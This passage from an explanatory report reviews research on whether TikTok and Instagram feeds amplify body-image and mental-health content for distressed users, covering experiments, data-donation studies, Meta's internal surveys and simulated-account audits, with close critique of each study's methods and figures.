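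Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, used harsher material and a longer exposure. They randomly assigned 273 women aged 18 to 28 to watch seven to eight minutes of TikTok videos. One group saw pro-anorexia videos, in which women restricted their food, joked about disordered eating and gave tips for suppressing hunger, along with about a minute of workouts and diet advice. The other group saw nature, cooking, animals and comedy. On a nine-point scale, satisfaction with body image fell from 4.10 to 3.66 in the first group and from 4.39 to 4.22 in the second, so the extra fall due to the pro-anorexia videos was about a quarter of a point. The first group also endorsed society's beauty standards slightly more strongly after watching, while the second group endorsed them slightly less.

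Surprisingly, women who watched the neutral videos of animals and recipes also became less happy with their bodies. Blackburn and Hogg suggest that answering the same questions twice drew attention to appearance, or that glimpses of arms, legs and hands in the neutral videos were enough to prompt comparison. Without a comparison group, researchers would have attributed the whole fall in satisfaction among women who watched the pro-anorexia videos to those videos. Of the 838 women who agreed to take part, 555 did not finish, and most of them left during questionnaires on body image or eating that came before the videos. The women most troubled by those subjects may have been the most likely to leave, in which case the experiment could understate the effect on them.

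Not every experiment finds an effect on body image. Pryde and Prichard (2022) showed 120 young women either fitness-inspiration videos or art videos from TikTok. *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media* reports that the fitness videos worsened mood and increased comparison but did not change body dissatisfaction. Blackburn and Hogg think this may be because such videos emphasise what bodies can do. If so, the effect of Ines's exercise videos could depend on whether she focuses on the exercise or the stomach.

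Jones, Pasternak and Heerey (2026), in *The impact of appearance-focussed social media and self-objectification on mood*, had 323 women and feminine-identifying people rate their mood after each of 20 TikTok videos. Those with a stronger general tendency to self-objectify were more prone to increases in negative mood. They also became more focused on their appearance after body-positive videos, which are meant to encourage acceptance of all bodies. Replacing videos of thin women with body-positive ones might therefore help these viewers less than intended.

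These experiments test the exposure link only over minutes. In *TikTok and body image*, a university news article, Fardouly told Knight that it would be interesting to measure whether the effect builds up over a longer period. Unlike Kelly and Sharot, neither Gurtala and Fardouly nor Blackburn and Hogg let the women in their experiments choose what to watch next, so they could not see whether dissatisfaction made anyone linger on similar videos.

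### From dissatisfaction back to the screen

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can test for that return path. For *Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media*, Kvardova, Machackova and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,500 Czech adolescents aged 11 to 16 three times, at six-month intervals. They asked how satisfied the adolescents were with their bodies, and how often they saw, posted, shared or liked content about ideal bodies and how to get one. Their statistical model separated lasting differences between adolescents from each adolescent's departures from his or her own usual level. This let them test whether adolescents who were less satisfied with their bodies than usual in one survey reported more of this activity than usual six months later.

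Dissatisfaction did not predict later activity, with coefficients close to zero (0.01 and −0.004). Activity did not predict later dissatisfaction either (0.01 and 0.04). The results were similar for girls and boys. The activity measure included what the adolescents saw as well as what they did, so a feed that showed dissatisfied users more such content should also have contributed to the link from dissatisfaction to later activity. The survey is therefore evidence against a strong, lasting effect on the average adolescent, whether through the user's choices or the app's recommendations.

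It is less informative about someone like Ines. Only about one in ten of these adolescents were dissatisfied with their bodies. Fewer than half of the original group completed the third survey, and those most involved in appearance-related activity were especially likely to have dropped out. Six months is also a long gap for studying a process that might run from one evening to the next. If a loop had pushed both dissatisfaction and viewing to a new level within weeks, both would be high in the same survey, but neither would necessarily predict a further rise in the other.

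Other surveys have found different results, partly because they use different methods. *Prospective and indirect relationships between social media use and body satisfaction* (Jarman, Marques and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,911 adolescents for a year. Higher social media use predicted more comparison and stronger attachment to the thin ideal, which in turn predicted lower body satisfaction. The study also found associations in the reverse direction. Kvardova and colleagues object that the type of model Jarman's team used mixes lasting differences between people with changes within each person. An adolescent who is always online and always unhappy with her body can contribute to such a result even if neither tendency caused the other.

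*The longitudinal associations between appearance-focused social network site use and body dissatisfaction* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 1,999 Chinese students, those who viewed more appearance-related content were slightly more dissatisfied with their bodies a year later. The analysis did not adjust for how dissatisfied the students were at the start, so reverse causation could explain the whole association. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for a loop.

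A smaller Chinese study had the opposite result. *Longitudinal Relationships Between Ideal Body Short-Form Video Exposure, Self-Objectification, and Preference* (Zheng and Zhao, 2024) surveyed 215 women twice, six months apart. Those who watched more videos of thin women self-objectified slightly less at the second survey, and self-objectification did not predict how many such videos women watched later. Zheng and Zhao suggest that the videos may have encouraged some viewers to exercise and so to care more about what their bodies could do. They measured viewing with a single question and advise caution. A loop would also be weaker if people avoided such media. Zheng and Zhao cite earlier work by Aubrey in which people who self-objectified more saw less sexually objectifying media a year later, perhaps because they avoided it.

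The clearest sign that distressed users return to harmful content comes from people with eating problems. According to *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a 2026 review of research on TikTok and eating disorders, Strickland and colleagues found that participants with more disordered eating at the start engaged more with restrictive-eating content on TikTok nine weeks later. They may have looked for it, TikTok may have shown them more of it, or both. Separating these explanations requires records of what appeared in their feeds.

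## TikTok feeds of people with and without eating disorders

In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (2024), Griffiths, Harris and colleagues at the University of Melbourne analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok had delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, 76% of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. The people with eating disorders received more videos about appearance, dieting and exercise than the controls, and many times more videos that encouraged eating disorders. These feeds reflect both what users did and how TikTok responded, so they don't separate the effect of users' behaviour from the effect of TikTok's recommendations.

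### From data request to hashtag

The team used data donation. In a 2023 recruitment notice, the InsideOut Institute's *A study of TikTok use*, they asked volunteers aged 16 or over to request their records from TikTok, upload those from the previous month and complete a questionnaire about body image and eating disorders. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about what appear to be the same 42 patients. The researchers advertised to psychology students and through Australian eating-disorder support organisations. The patients' average age was 22, and all who disclosed their gender were female. They reported their own diagnoses, which the researchers did not confirm by interview.

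The records contained the web address of each video, and a program used these to collect the hashtags, the searchable labels people add to their posts. In 2024 the team sorted videos using fixed lists of hashtags. This method can classify a million videos, but it misses any that have no relevant hashtag or a deliberately misspelled one. For the 2026 paper, the team also counted near matches to tags such as #proana. About a quarter of the eating-disorder videos they identified had both recovery hashtags and hashtags promoting eating disorders, so hashtags don't reliably show what a video encourages.

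How the team recruited volunteers may have widened the difference between the groups. The recruitment notice said the study was about appearance-oriented videos, which may have attracted patients who had already noticed a lot of them. Patients who came through support organisations may also have been watching recovery videos, which tend to appear in the same feeds as harmful ones.

### What an increase of 4,343% means

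A psychotherapist's article, *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, quotes the differences between the two groups' feeds. The last column gives each percentage as a multiple.

| Type of video | Increase for patients | Times as likely as for controls |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 146% | 2.5 |
| Exercise | 142% | 2.4 |
| Dieting | 335% | 4.4 |
| Toxic eating-disorder content | 4,343% | 44 |

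The last percentage is easy to misread. In *Ask the expert* (DeJong, 2026), the psychologist Blair Burnette said that people with eating disorders receive "over 4,000 times more" eating-disorder videos, but the correct multiple is about 44.

Even 44 times as many videos could be very few if controls rarely received them. *Blurring the Boundaries* reports that the patients received an average of 5,871 videos in the month, of which 39 had hashtags promoting eating disorders. Dividing 39 by 44 gives a rough estimate of one such video a month for a typical control, compared with more than one a day for the patients. That could matter to someone with anorexia, but it is still a small part of a feed with almost 200 videos a day.

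This estimate is rough, partly because the 39 videos exclude those that also had recovery hashtags. Including them would probably more than double the figure. The two papers also seem to have counted videos differently. The 2024 total averages about 11,300 videos per person, nearly twice the patients' average in the later paper. If both counts were complete and covered the same patients, the controls would have received almost three times as many videos as the patients. However, the team reports that the two groups used TikTok equally.

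Patients' feeds also differed widely. Videos promoting eating disorders made up 1.2% of patients' feeds on average, but the median was only 0.3%, and some patients received none. In one patient's feed the share was 20%, which accounts for about two-fifths of the average. That patient received at most about 780 videos in the month, since no patient received more than 157 that promoted eating disorders.

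A smaller percentage increase can add many more videos if the category is more common to begin with. Suppose appearance videos made up 10% of a control's feed of 5,900 videos, an invented but plausible share. An increase of 146% would add about 860 videos a month, compared with 38 extra toxic ones. A pro-anorexia video may well do more harm than a video about clothes or make-up. But the experiments on body image found that ordinary idealised content can also lower satisfaction, so the category with the largest percentage increase in the table isn't necessarily the largest source of harm.

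### Liking a video and choosing it

Griffiths and colleagues also compared what users liked with what TikTok showed them. In their research review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) report that patients were slightly more likely than controls to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. They think this points to feedback loops driven by passive signals such as watching time, rather than by likes. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* repeats the suggestion that TikTok's algorithm responds more to viewing time than to likes.

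That is plausible, since TikTok predicts how long people will watch. But people who are almost equally likely to like a given video can still differ greatly in how many they like. Suppose a control receives 100 dieting videos and likes 5% of them, while a patient receives 435 and likes 6%. The patient has liked 26 dieting videos and the control five. A system that learned only from likes could still learn to send the patient more. In the models of preference amplification, a slight initial leaning can also grow into a large difference, so a small gap in liking does not rule out likes as a cause.

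Likes are also a poor measure of what people choose to watch. Ines watched the exercise video to the end without liking it. If she had donated her records, an analysis of likes would not have distinguished her from a girl who swiped past every dieting video. Burnette told DeJong that patients receive more eating-disorder videos whether or not they engage with them "in any way", but also that TikTok picks up on a few seconds' hovering over a video, which is a form of engagement that likes don't record.

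The team may be able to estimate some of the missing watch times. According to the University of Melbourne's *TikTok use among people with and without eating disorders*, the donated records include the time each video was viewed. The gap before the next video roughly shows how long the person watched, unless they put the phone down. Researchers could therefore check whether patients lingered on dieting videos and whether more such videos followed.

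### Selection or amplification

The difference between the groups could come from users' own choices, amplification by the algorithm, or both. The researchers can't tell from a video's address and viewing time whether it came from the For You feed, a followed account or a search. Users may therefore have sought out some of the videos that the researchers describe as delivered by the algorithm.

The controls' feeds also do not show what the patients would have seen without personalisation, because TikTok had personalised the controls' feeds too, perhaps by showing them fewer dieting videos than an unpersonalised feed would contain. The records cover only one month, and some patients' feeds may have adapted to their illness years earlier.

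*TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing* reports a survey of 335 TikTok users. A third said they had seen content promoting eating disorders, and only 6% of those said they had looked for it. If their memories are accurate, deliberate searching explains little of this exposure. But people can linger on videos they never looked for, so the survey does not show that TikTok supplied the content regardless of their behaviour.

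### The same time on TikTok

An early student project, the University of Melbourne's *A Study of TikTok Content*, predicted that people who used TikTok more would have more severe symptoms. But patients and controls in the 2024 study used it for statistically identical amounts of time, although patients reported finding it much harder to stop. Patients also reported comparing their appearance with that of people on TikTok more often, a large difference of 0.86 standard deviations. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the combination of content, curation and existing vulnerability rather than in social media use generally. Equal use suggests that any loop works by changing what patients watch, without adding much to their total time on the app, but it is weak evidence about what caused their illness.

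The 2024 study also found that people whose feeds were more skewed towards the four types of video had more severe symptoms. Such a link can arise simply because patients have both worse symptoms and more of these videos than controls do. Comparing patients only with one another avoids this problem. *Blurring the Boundaries* found no such link among the 42 patients. The correlation of symptom severity with the share of videos promoting eating disorders was 0.08, and with the number of such videos −0.01.

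The later paper's result doesn't support the idea that the sickest patients receive the most toxic videos, but it doesn't prove that the videos are harmless either. With so few people, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.41 and could easily have missed a weaker one. The paper also left out the much more common videos about appearance, exercise and dieting.

### Twenty recommendations per student

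Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, tried to connect engagement, recommendations and symptoms in one model. They recruited 230 students at the University of Western Australia, 78% of them women, who had used TikTok for at least four weeks. Each student looked up the last 20 videos TikTok had recommended (Dolan, 2024, *Can TikTok exacerbate eating disorders?*). The students noted whether each video concerned appearance or eating, had relevant hashtags or showed bodies they found attractive, and whether they had liked, commented on or shared it. Questionnaires measured eating-disorder symptoms over the past 28 days and how often the students compared themselves with better-looking people on social media.

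Dondzilo and colleagues tested a chain of associations. Students who engaged more with appearance and eating content had a higher proportion of it in their recommendations. Those with a higher proportion compared themselves with better-looking people more often, and students who made these comparisons more often had worse symptoms. The chain was statistically significant when the researchers identified the content by its hashtags or by whether the students found the bodies attractive. Average screen time was unrelated to symptoms or comparisons, which fits the Melbourne finding of equal use.

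Comparisons are the study's most useful addition because they suggest how a feed might worsen symptoms without taking up more of a person's time. But this causal order is an assumption. Students with worse symptoms may instead compare themselves with others more, and so engage more with videos of attractive people. Dondzilo and colleagues measured everything at about the same time, so they could not distinguish these possibilities.

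The association in the first step of the chain may also reflect how the students reported their engagement. If they reported it for the same 20 videos that they used to describe their recommendations, TikTok had recommended each video before the student could like it. Students who received more appearance videos had more opportunities to like one, so the two measures would tend to rise together even if TikTok ignored likes. Griffiths and colleagues write in their review that this study demonstrated that engagement predicted increased recommendation of similar material. The study shows an association but not an increase, because nobody recorded what TikTok recommended before and after the students engaged.

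Twenty videos are also too few to measure rare content. If 0.3% of the videos in a student's feed promoted eating disorders, the median for the Melbourne patients, a sample of 20 would have only about a 6% chance of including one. The method works better for ordinary videos of attractive people, which are much more common. Because the students judged the videos themselves, they could also count an untagged video of a flat stomach, which a method based on hashtags would miss.

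### Repeating the comparison

No independent replication of the Melbourne comparison had appeared by October 2025, the date of the literature search for *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*. That review of 58 articles describes the use of individuals' own data as unique. *Blurring the Boundaries* reanalyses data from what seem to be the same patients, without controls, so it cannot confirm the difference between the groups. Meta's comparison of teenagers on Instagram is closer to a replication, but it covers a different platform and teenagers who felt bad about their bodies rather than diagnosed patients.

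In interviews for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), young people in Britain with experience of eating disorders said TikTok's feed drew them into harmful echo chambers, which is consistent with the Melbourne results. TikTok responded that a small number of interviews covering several platforms did not represent the experience on TikTok, as Padgett reports in *TikTok can trap young people in an 'abusive relationship'*. The company added that it removes content promoting disordered eating and interrupts repetitive patterns in the feed. Its objection about sample size would also apply to the 42 Melbourne patients, though their viewing records do not depend on memory. Griffiths has provided paid expertise to TikTok and unpaid expertise to Meta, and states that no outside party influenced the 2026 review.

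The Melbourne team has also designed a longer study, due to end in August 2026. According to NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use*, people with eating disorders would answer questions about eating, exercise and appearance every evening for 28 days, and upload their TikTok records monthly for six months. Researchers could use both sets of data to check whether people watch dieting videos for longer after a bad evening, whether TikTok then shows them more of these videos, and whether the following evenings are worse. The plan does not include changing anyone's feed, so researchers could not rule out an outside event as the cause of such a sequence.

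## Meta's study of teenagers who felt bad about their bodies

During the 2023–2024 school year, researchers at Meta, which owns Instagram, asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and sampled what those teenagers saw on the app over three months. The 223 who often felt bad saw about three times as much material about bodies and eating as the rest. The study was not public until October 2025, when Reuters published a redacted copy with its article *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

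### What the teenagers saw

The researchers sampled the posts by hand so they could judge pictures that a hashtag search would miss. They used the term "eating disorder adjacent content" for posts that prominently displayed the chest, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. This broad category could include both a bikini photograph and a post about skipping meals, and Instagram's rules allowed such posts.

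This material made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. The 223 were 19% of the sample and, if everyone saw the same number of posts, received 43% of the material. The other 57% went to teenagers who did not often feel bad about their bodies after using Instagram, so plenty of people see these posts without reporting frequent harm.

The 223 teenagers also saw more of a wider class of sensitive content, which Meta divides into "mature themes", "risky behavior", "harm & cruelty" and "suffering". Examples in the study included fight videos and a close-up of a woman's cut neck. In total, sensitive content made up 27% of what the 223 saw and 13.6% of what the others saw. Reuters does not make clear whether these totals include the posts about bodies and eating. If they do, the remaining sensitive content made up 16.5% and 10.3%, a ratio of 1.6. If they don't,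 the ratio is 2.

The teenagers who felt bad about their bodies also saw more fights in their feeds. Shame might lead them to dieting videos, but it would not by itself explain the fights. A general tendency to stop at disturbing posts might, as might a difference in age, since older teenagers may follow different accounts. Reuters does not mention any adjustment for age, gender or time spent on the app. It also gives only averages, which a few extreme feeds can raise, as one patient's did in the Melbourne study.

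### Posts the filters were not built to catch

Meta had designed its existing screening tools to find posts that break its rules. The tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content, which did not break those rules. The researchers called this result "not necessarily surprising", because the company had only recently begun building an algorithm to detect this kind of material.

A recommender system can show users such posts without detecting what they contain, because it matches posts to users by behaviour. Withholding the posts is harder, because the company must first identify them. Parents, paediatricians and Meta's own advisory council on eating disorders and body image had all urged Instagram to limit how much of this content teenagers see, but at the time of the study Meta had no working way to do so on a large scale.

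### What feed records add to a survey

A survey alone would have relied on the teenagers' memories of what they had seen. A girl who is ashamed of her stomach may remember the flat stomachs in her feed while a friend with an identical feed forgets them, so a survey would show a difference in exposure that did not exist. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a March 2025 deposition quoted in Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). The survey in that headline asked users aged 13 to 15 whether they had seen nudity or sexual images they did not want to see, so its results depended entirely on what they remembered and how they understood the question.

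Meta's researchers combined teenagers' survey answers about how they felt with the platform's records of the posts they had been shown. Feed records alone could show that a teenager received a hundred bikini photographs, but not whether she minded. Because the researchers did not rely on teenagers to remember the posts, faulty memories of them could not create the association. The researchers also did not need volunteers to donate their records, as the Melbourne team did, although teenagers who answer a company's survey may still differ from those who ignore it. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methodology robust. The study could be weaker if the people classifying the posts knew which teenagers had reported feeling bad, since that might have swayed them in borderline cases. Reuters does not report whether they knew.

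The survey question asked about feeling bad after using Instagram, so a girl who dislikes her body all day but doesn't connect this with Instagram could answer "never" and end up in the comparison group. A girl whose feed is full of bodies also has more occasions to feel bad after looking at it. The 223 are therefore teenagers who associate Instagram with feeling worse, a narrower group than teenagers who are unhappy with their bodies. This makes the study weaker evidence of what Instagram shows unhappy teenagers in general.

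### Which came first

Meta's researchers wrote that "it is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings". They noted that teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be seeking out the material.

The gap of 7.2 percentage points between the two groups could appear with or without a loop. In the small model of Ines's loop, k is the effect of distress on the feed and b is the effect of the feed on distress. If teenagers differ mainly in the distress they bring to the app, the gap reflects k and could appear even if b were zero and the posts did no harm. If they differ mainly in which accounts they follow, the gap could appear even if k were zero, because some teenagers would see more of the posts and feel worse as a result. A loop, in which both k and b are above zero, could produce the same gap. Knowing the order of events would help, but Reuters does not say whether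 the three months of posts came before or after a teenager answered the survey.

Radesky told Reuters that the findings support the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She argued that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed, not from searches. That makes deliberate searching less likely to explain the whole gap, but a feed can also contain advertisements and posts from accounts the user chose to follow. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) describes Lindsay Dubin, then 19, who watched Instagram stories for two minutes and saw 33 from accounts she followed and 14 advertisements, many of which focused on physical appearance. She also said that after she searched for workouts, Instagram filled her Explore page with weight-loss advice and pictures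 of the "ideal" body. The percentages Reuters reports from Meta's study combine everything the teenagers saw, so they don't show how much came from recommendations.

Meta could investigate by withholding these posts from a randomly chosen half of teenagers and asking both halves how they felt. It ran a similar test in a pilot called Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on photos because teenagers in focus groups had said the numbers made them anxious. According to Wells and colleagues, staff told the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2020 that they "didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". Perhaps those measures were too general to detect a small relief from anxiety. But the result is a reason not to assume that removing something teenagers blame for their unhappiness will make them happier.

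### One in three of whom?

Wells and colleagues brought Meta's earlier research on body image to public attention in a *Wall Street Journal* article based on leaked documents. In a March 2020 presentation, researchers at the company, then called Facebook, reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The wording on a 2019 slide was blunter: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

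Within two weeks, the company's head of research replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). She explained that the survey first asked people whether they had a particular problem, then asked only those who said yes whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect. The one in three were therefore a third of the girls who reported body-image problems, not of all girls. If, hypothetically, 40% of girls had such problems, about 13% of all girls would have said Instagram made those problems worse.

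Raychoudhury also published results for other problems. The 32.5% in the table is what remains after subtracting the two percentages she gives for body image.

| Problem girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |

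Her correction matters because many readers must have taken the slide to mean a third of all girls. But she was wrong that the Journal had not made the distinction explicit. The article described the slide as "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues" and gave the 32% figure with the words "when they felt bad about their bodies". She also emphasised, correctly, that most girls with body-image problems said Instagram helped or made no difference. But about 60% of those who reported an effect said it made things worse, and body image was the only one of the 12 problems on the slide for which more girls reported harm than help.

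Raychoudhury pointed out that the research did not measure cause and effect, and that some of it relied on only 40 teenagers. These limits apply as much to the answers that Instagram relieved loneliness as to the answers that it harmed body image. A girl who says the app eased her sadness may not know whether she would have cheered up anyway.

In the leaked March 2020 material, the researchers warned that the Explore page could send users deep into harmful content. They also found that teenagers struggling with Instagram's effects did not necessarily stop using it. One research manager told colleagues that teenagers often knew that what they saw was bad for their mental health but felt unable to stop.

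Wells and colleagues report that in 2021, before its 2023–2024 study, Meta had already surveyed tens of thousands of people and paired their answers with data on how long they used Instagram and what they saw. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and Teens* summarises what may be one of these surveys, which asked 50,590 people in ten countries about comparing their appearance with others'. In March 2021, researchers recommended showing users less celebrity content about fashion, beauty and relationships and more posts from close friends. At least one employee questioned the idea on the company's message board. Two of Meta's researchers told the Journal that the causes of some of their findings were unclear and that they struggled to determine which users were most at risk.

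### Changes to teenage accounts

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the 2023–2024 study was proof of the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He said that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed teenagers on Instagram. The company had also just announced that it would try to keep what minors see in line with the standards for PG-13, an American film rating that cautions parents about material unsuitable for children under 13.

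These changes may reduce exposure to fights and injuries more than exposure to idealised bodies. Stone's figure covers age-restricted content, and it is unclear how many of the posts about bodies and eating are age-restricted. A film rating also doesn't account for repetition, so fifty exercise videos like the one Ines watched could all meet the standard. Stone did not say whether teenagers felt better after the reduction. Meta would need to measure that to learn whether the posts had been harming them.

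Outside groups have questioned how well the protections work. For Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds*, members of a youth coalition tested five new Instagram Teen Accounts, which have default protections for minors, in spring 2025. Instagram recommended body-image or disordered-eating content to four of them. Five accounts are too few to estimate how common this is, and the test came before the reduction that Stone described. Fortune (2026) describes another report, which found that Instagram recommended self-harm and body-image content to teenage accounts. Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative".

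### The court cases of 2026

Lawsuits against Meta made more of its internal research public in 2026, but the evidence that drew attention in court was mostly about other questions. In February, a former Meta researcher told a jury in New Mexico that internal research had found teenagers more likely to see inappropriate content on Instagram (Yuan, 2026, *Meta research showed harms to teens, former researcher says*). In August, 29 states took Meta to trial in California. Their lawyers accused the company of hiding research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). They also showed the jury documents that they said proved Meta knew that teenagers were more likely than adults to see harmful content and that few teenagers used its safety tools (MLex, 2026).

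Testing whether distress changes a feed requires comparing teenagers who feel bad with teenagers who don't, or comparing the same teenager's good and bad weeks. Comparing teenagers with adults doesn't test this, though a difference between them could matter a great deal for child safety.

The California trial ended in a settlement of about $17 billion, which the judge approved on 26 August, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports. Meta also agreed to what NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) calls sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook. More documents that emerged in the autumn show that Meta rejected proposals from its own staff to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

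Neither body-image study appears in these accounts of the evidence. The main public source for the 2023–2024 study is still the redacted copy that Reuters published. For the earlier research, the main sources are the leaked documents and the two slide decks that Meta released with its own annotations in 2021. The court files may contain more. The docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records a batch of partially unsealed Meta exhibits filed on 27 March 2026, but lists them only by number.

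## Searching for help: tests with simulated accounts

The Melbourne and Meta studies could not separate what users chose from what the platform added. Simulated accounts avoid this problem because researchers script what they watch. Jamie and colleagues used such accounts to find out what TikTok recommends after a search for help with depression, and whether the recommendations differ after a search that only expresses despair.

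### Thirty new accounts

Researchers created 30 TikTok accounts with American internet addresses and ran them from 1 to 7 January 2026. Half of the accounts began by searching for "I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?", which the researchers call distress-initiated searches. The other half began with "depression help" and "mental health advice". After each search, the account watched seven of the results for 10 to 15 seconds each. It then scrolled through 40 videos in the For You feed, and through 40 more on each of the next six days without searching again.

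While each video played, a language model used a screenshot to classify the video as about mental health or not. This took about seven seconds, roughly the time a person might need to decide whether to keep watching. Engaged accounts then watched mental-health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped everything else. Avoidant accounts did the opposite. Passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. No account liked a video or followed anyone.

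The test combined two kinds of search with three watching patterns, making six conditions with five accounts each. The accounts watched 8,727 videos in total. Each figure in the table's two columns is a share of all the videos that accounts in that condition watched.

| Watching pattern | First-day searches | Mental-health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
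| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

All the groups received similar amounts of mental-health content on the first day. For passive and avoidant accounts, it dropped sharply on the second day and stayed low. For engaged accounts, it kept rising for several days before levelling off at about 45% of what they watched, regardless of their searches. Watching therefore had a much larger effect than the wording of the search.

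The wording of the searches did seem to affect the mix of videos. Of the mental-health videos that engaged accounts received, 60% were potentially harmful after distress searches and 39% after help searches. Jamie and colleagues describe a "help-seeking paradox", in which a user who searches for help and watches what TikTok then recommends gets more supportive videos but still receives many harmful ones. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more potentially harmful videos than passive or avoidant accounts that had made the same searches, but also far more supportive ones.

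The label "potentially harmful" covers videos that depict or glorify self-harm, but also misinformation, symptom checklists that encourage people to diagnose themselves, and "good vibes only" messages that dismiss real illness. The checklists and "good vibes only" messages made up the largest shares, and videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common. Almost every daily session contained at least one potentially harmful video, even in the avoidant accounts, but that video could have been a slogan about positive thinking.

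### What the searches left behind

Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single mental-health search leaves "a lasting footprint", because passive and avoidant accounts kept receiving some mental-health videos all week. The design cannot support that conclusion, because every account searched and nobody knows how many of these videos TikTok would have shown a new account that had not. It may show any new American user a fair number, since the subject is popular. A group of passive accounts that skipped the searches would have provided the missing comparison. Even then, the footprint might have come from watching 14 search results, each for longer than a passive account watched anything in its feed, rather than from the search itself.

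The language model's errors add to the doubt. A person checked its decisions on 100 videos and found that it had identified every video about mental health, but that only 63% of the videos it put in that category belonged there. Over the whole study, it put about 25% of videos in the category. If the same error rate applied throughout, it wrongly included about 9% of all videos, or roughly one in nine of those on other subjects. An account that received no mental-health videos would then appear to have a share of about 11%, close to that of the avoidant accounts. This estimate is rough, because the check was small and errors may have been more common in some feeds than others, but avoidance may have worked much better than the published figures suggest.

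The shares in the table include the first day's search results as well as the feed. If nearly all of those results concerned mental health, such content made up about 7–9% of the feed alone for avoidant accounts, 13–17% for passive accounts and 43% for engaged accounts. The gap between engaged and avoidant accounts is the study's strongest result, and it is far too large for either the search results or the labelling errors to explain.

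The difference in harmful content between the two kinds of search is less certain. Software labelled the videos from their captions, hashtags and other text, and it made many mistakes. On a combined measure of false alarms and missed videos, where 100% is perfect, it scored about 65% for harmful videos and 64% for supportive ones. The published figures are also inconsistent. Another column, described as the harmful share of the feed without search results, gives 42% for engaged accounts after distress searches and 43% after help searches. These figures cannot be right if the overall shares are 27% and 18%, because only about one video in twenty was a search result. The column closely matches the estimates above for mental-health videos in the feed, so it may have the wrong heading. If the heading is correct, the wording of the search made almost no difference to how much harmful material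 engaged accounts received.

Even with perfect labels, five accounts per condition would be a small sample. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) ran ten new accounts registered to 13-year-olds and ten registered to young adults in Italy. The accounts scrolled for four days without searching. Software that read only the videos' descriptions classified fewer than 10% of the videos as harmful in both age groups, with a median of 2.3% for the teenage accounts. But two of the teenage accounts, which followed the same script as the rest, had shares of about 14% and 25%. In a group of five, one account at 25% instead of 2.3% would raise the average by more than four percentage points. Two such accounts could produce a difference as large as the one between distress and help searches.

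Xue and colleagues' figures cannot serve as the missing baseline for the American accounts. The figures come from another country, and the researchers counted gambling, alcohol and nudity as harmful, as well as self-harm and disordered eating.

The searches also differed in topic, since both distress searches mentioned loneliness and neither help search did. TikTok may have responded to that topic regardless of what the person wanted. Jamie and colleagues acknowledge that four phrases may not capture what people intend when they search. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing "I feel lonely" with "help with loneliness" and repeating the comparison for several other problems.

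### A feed with no preferences to follow

A smaller study did include an account that expressed no preferences. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) compared the feed of a new TikTok account that only scrolled through 200 videos with the feeds of accounts that each looked for one kind of video. Software judged every video from its description and soundtrack, and each account liked those that matched and skipped the others. It continued until it had seen at least 100 videos and liked four of the last ten, then scrolled through 50 more without liking any.

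An account that looked for videos about pets received about three times as many as the comparison account, and one that looked for sport received twice as many. An account that looked for sad videos on any subject had a feed that hardly differed from the comparison feed. But one that looked for sad videos about mental health received twice as many of these as the comparison account after about 125 videos, and three times as many by the end. Le and colleagues suggest that TikTok prioritizes a video's topic over its emotional tone.

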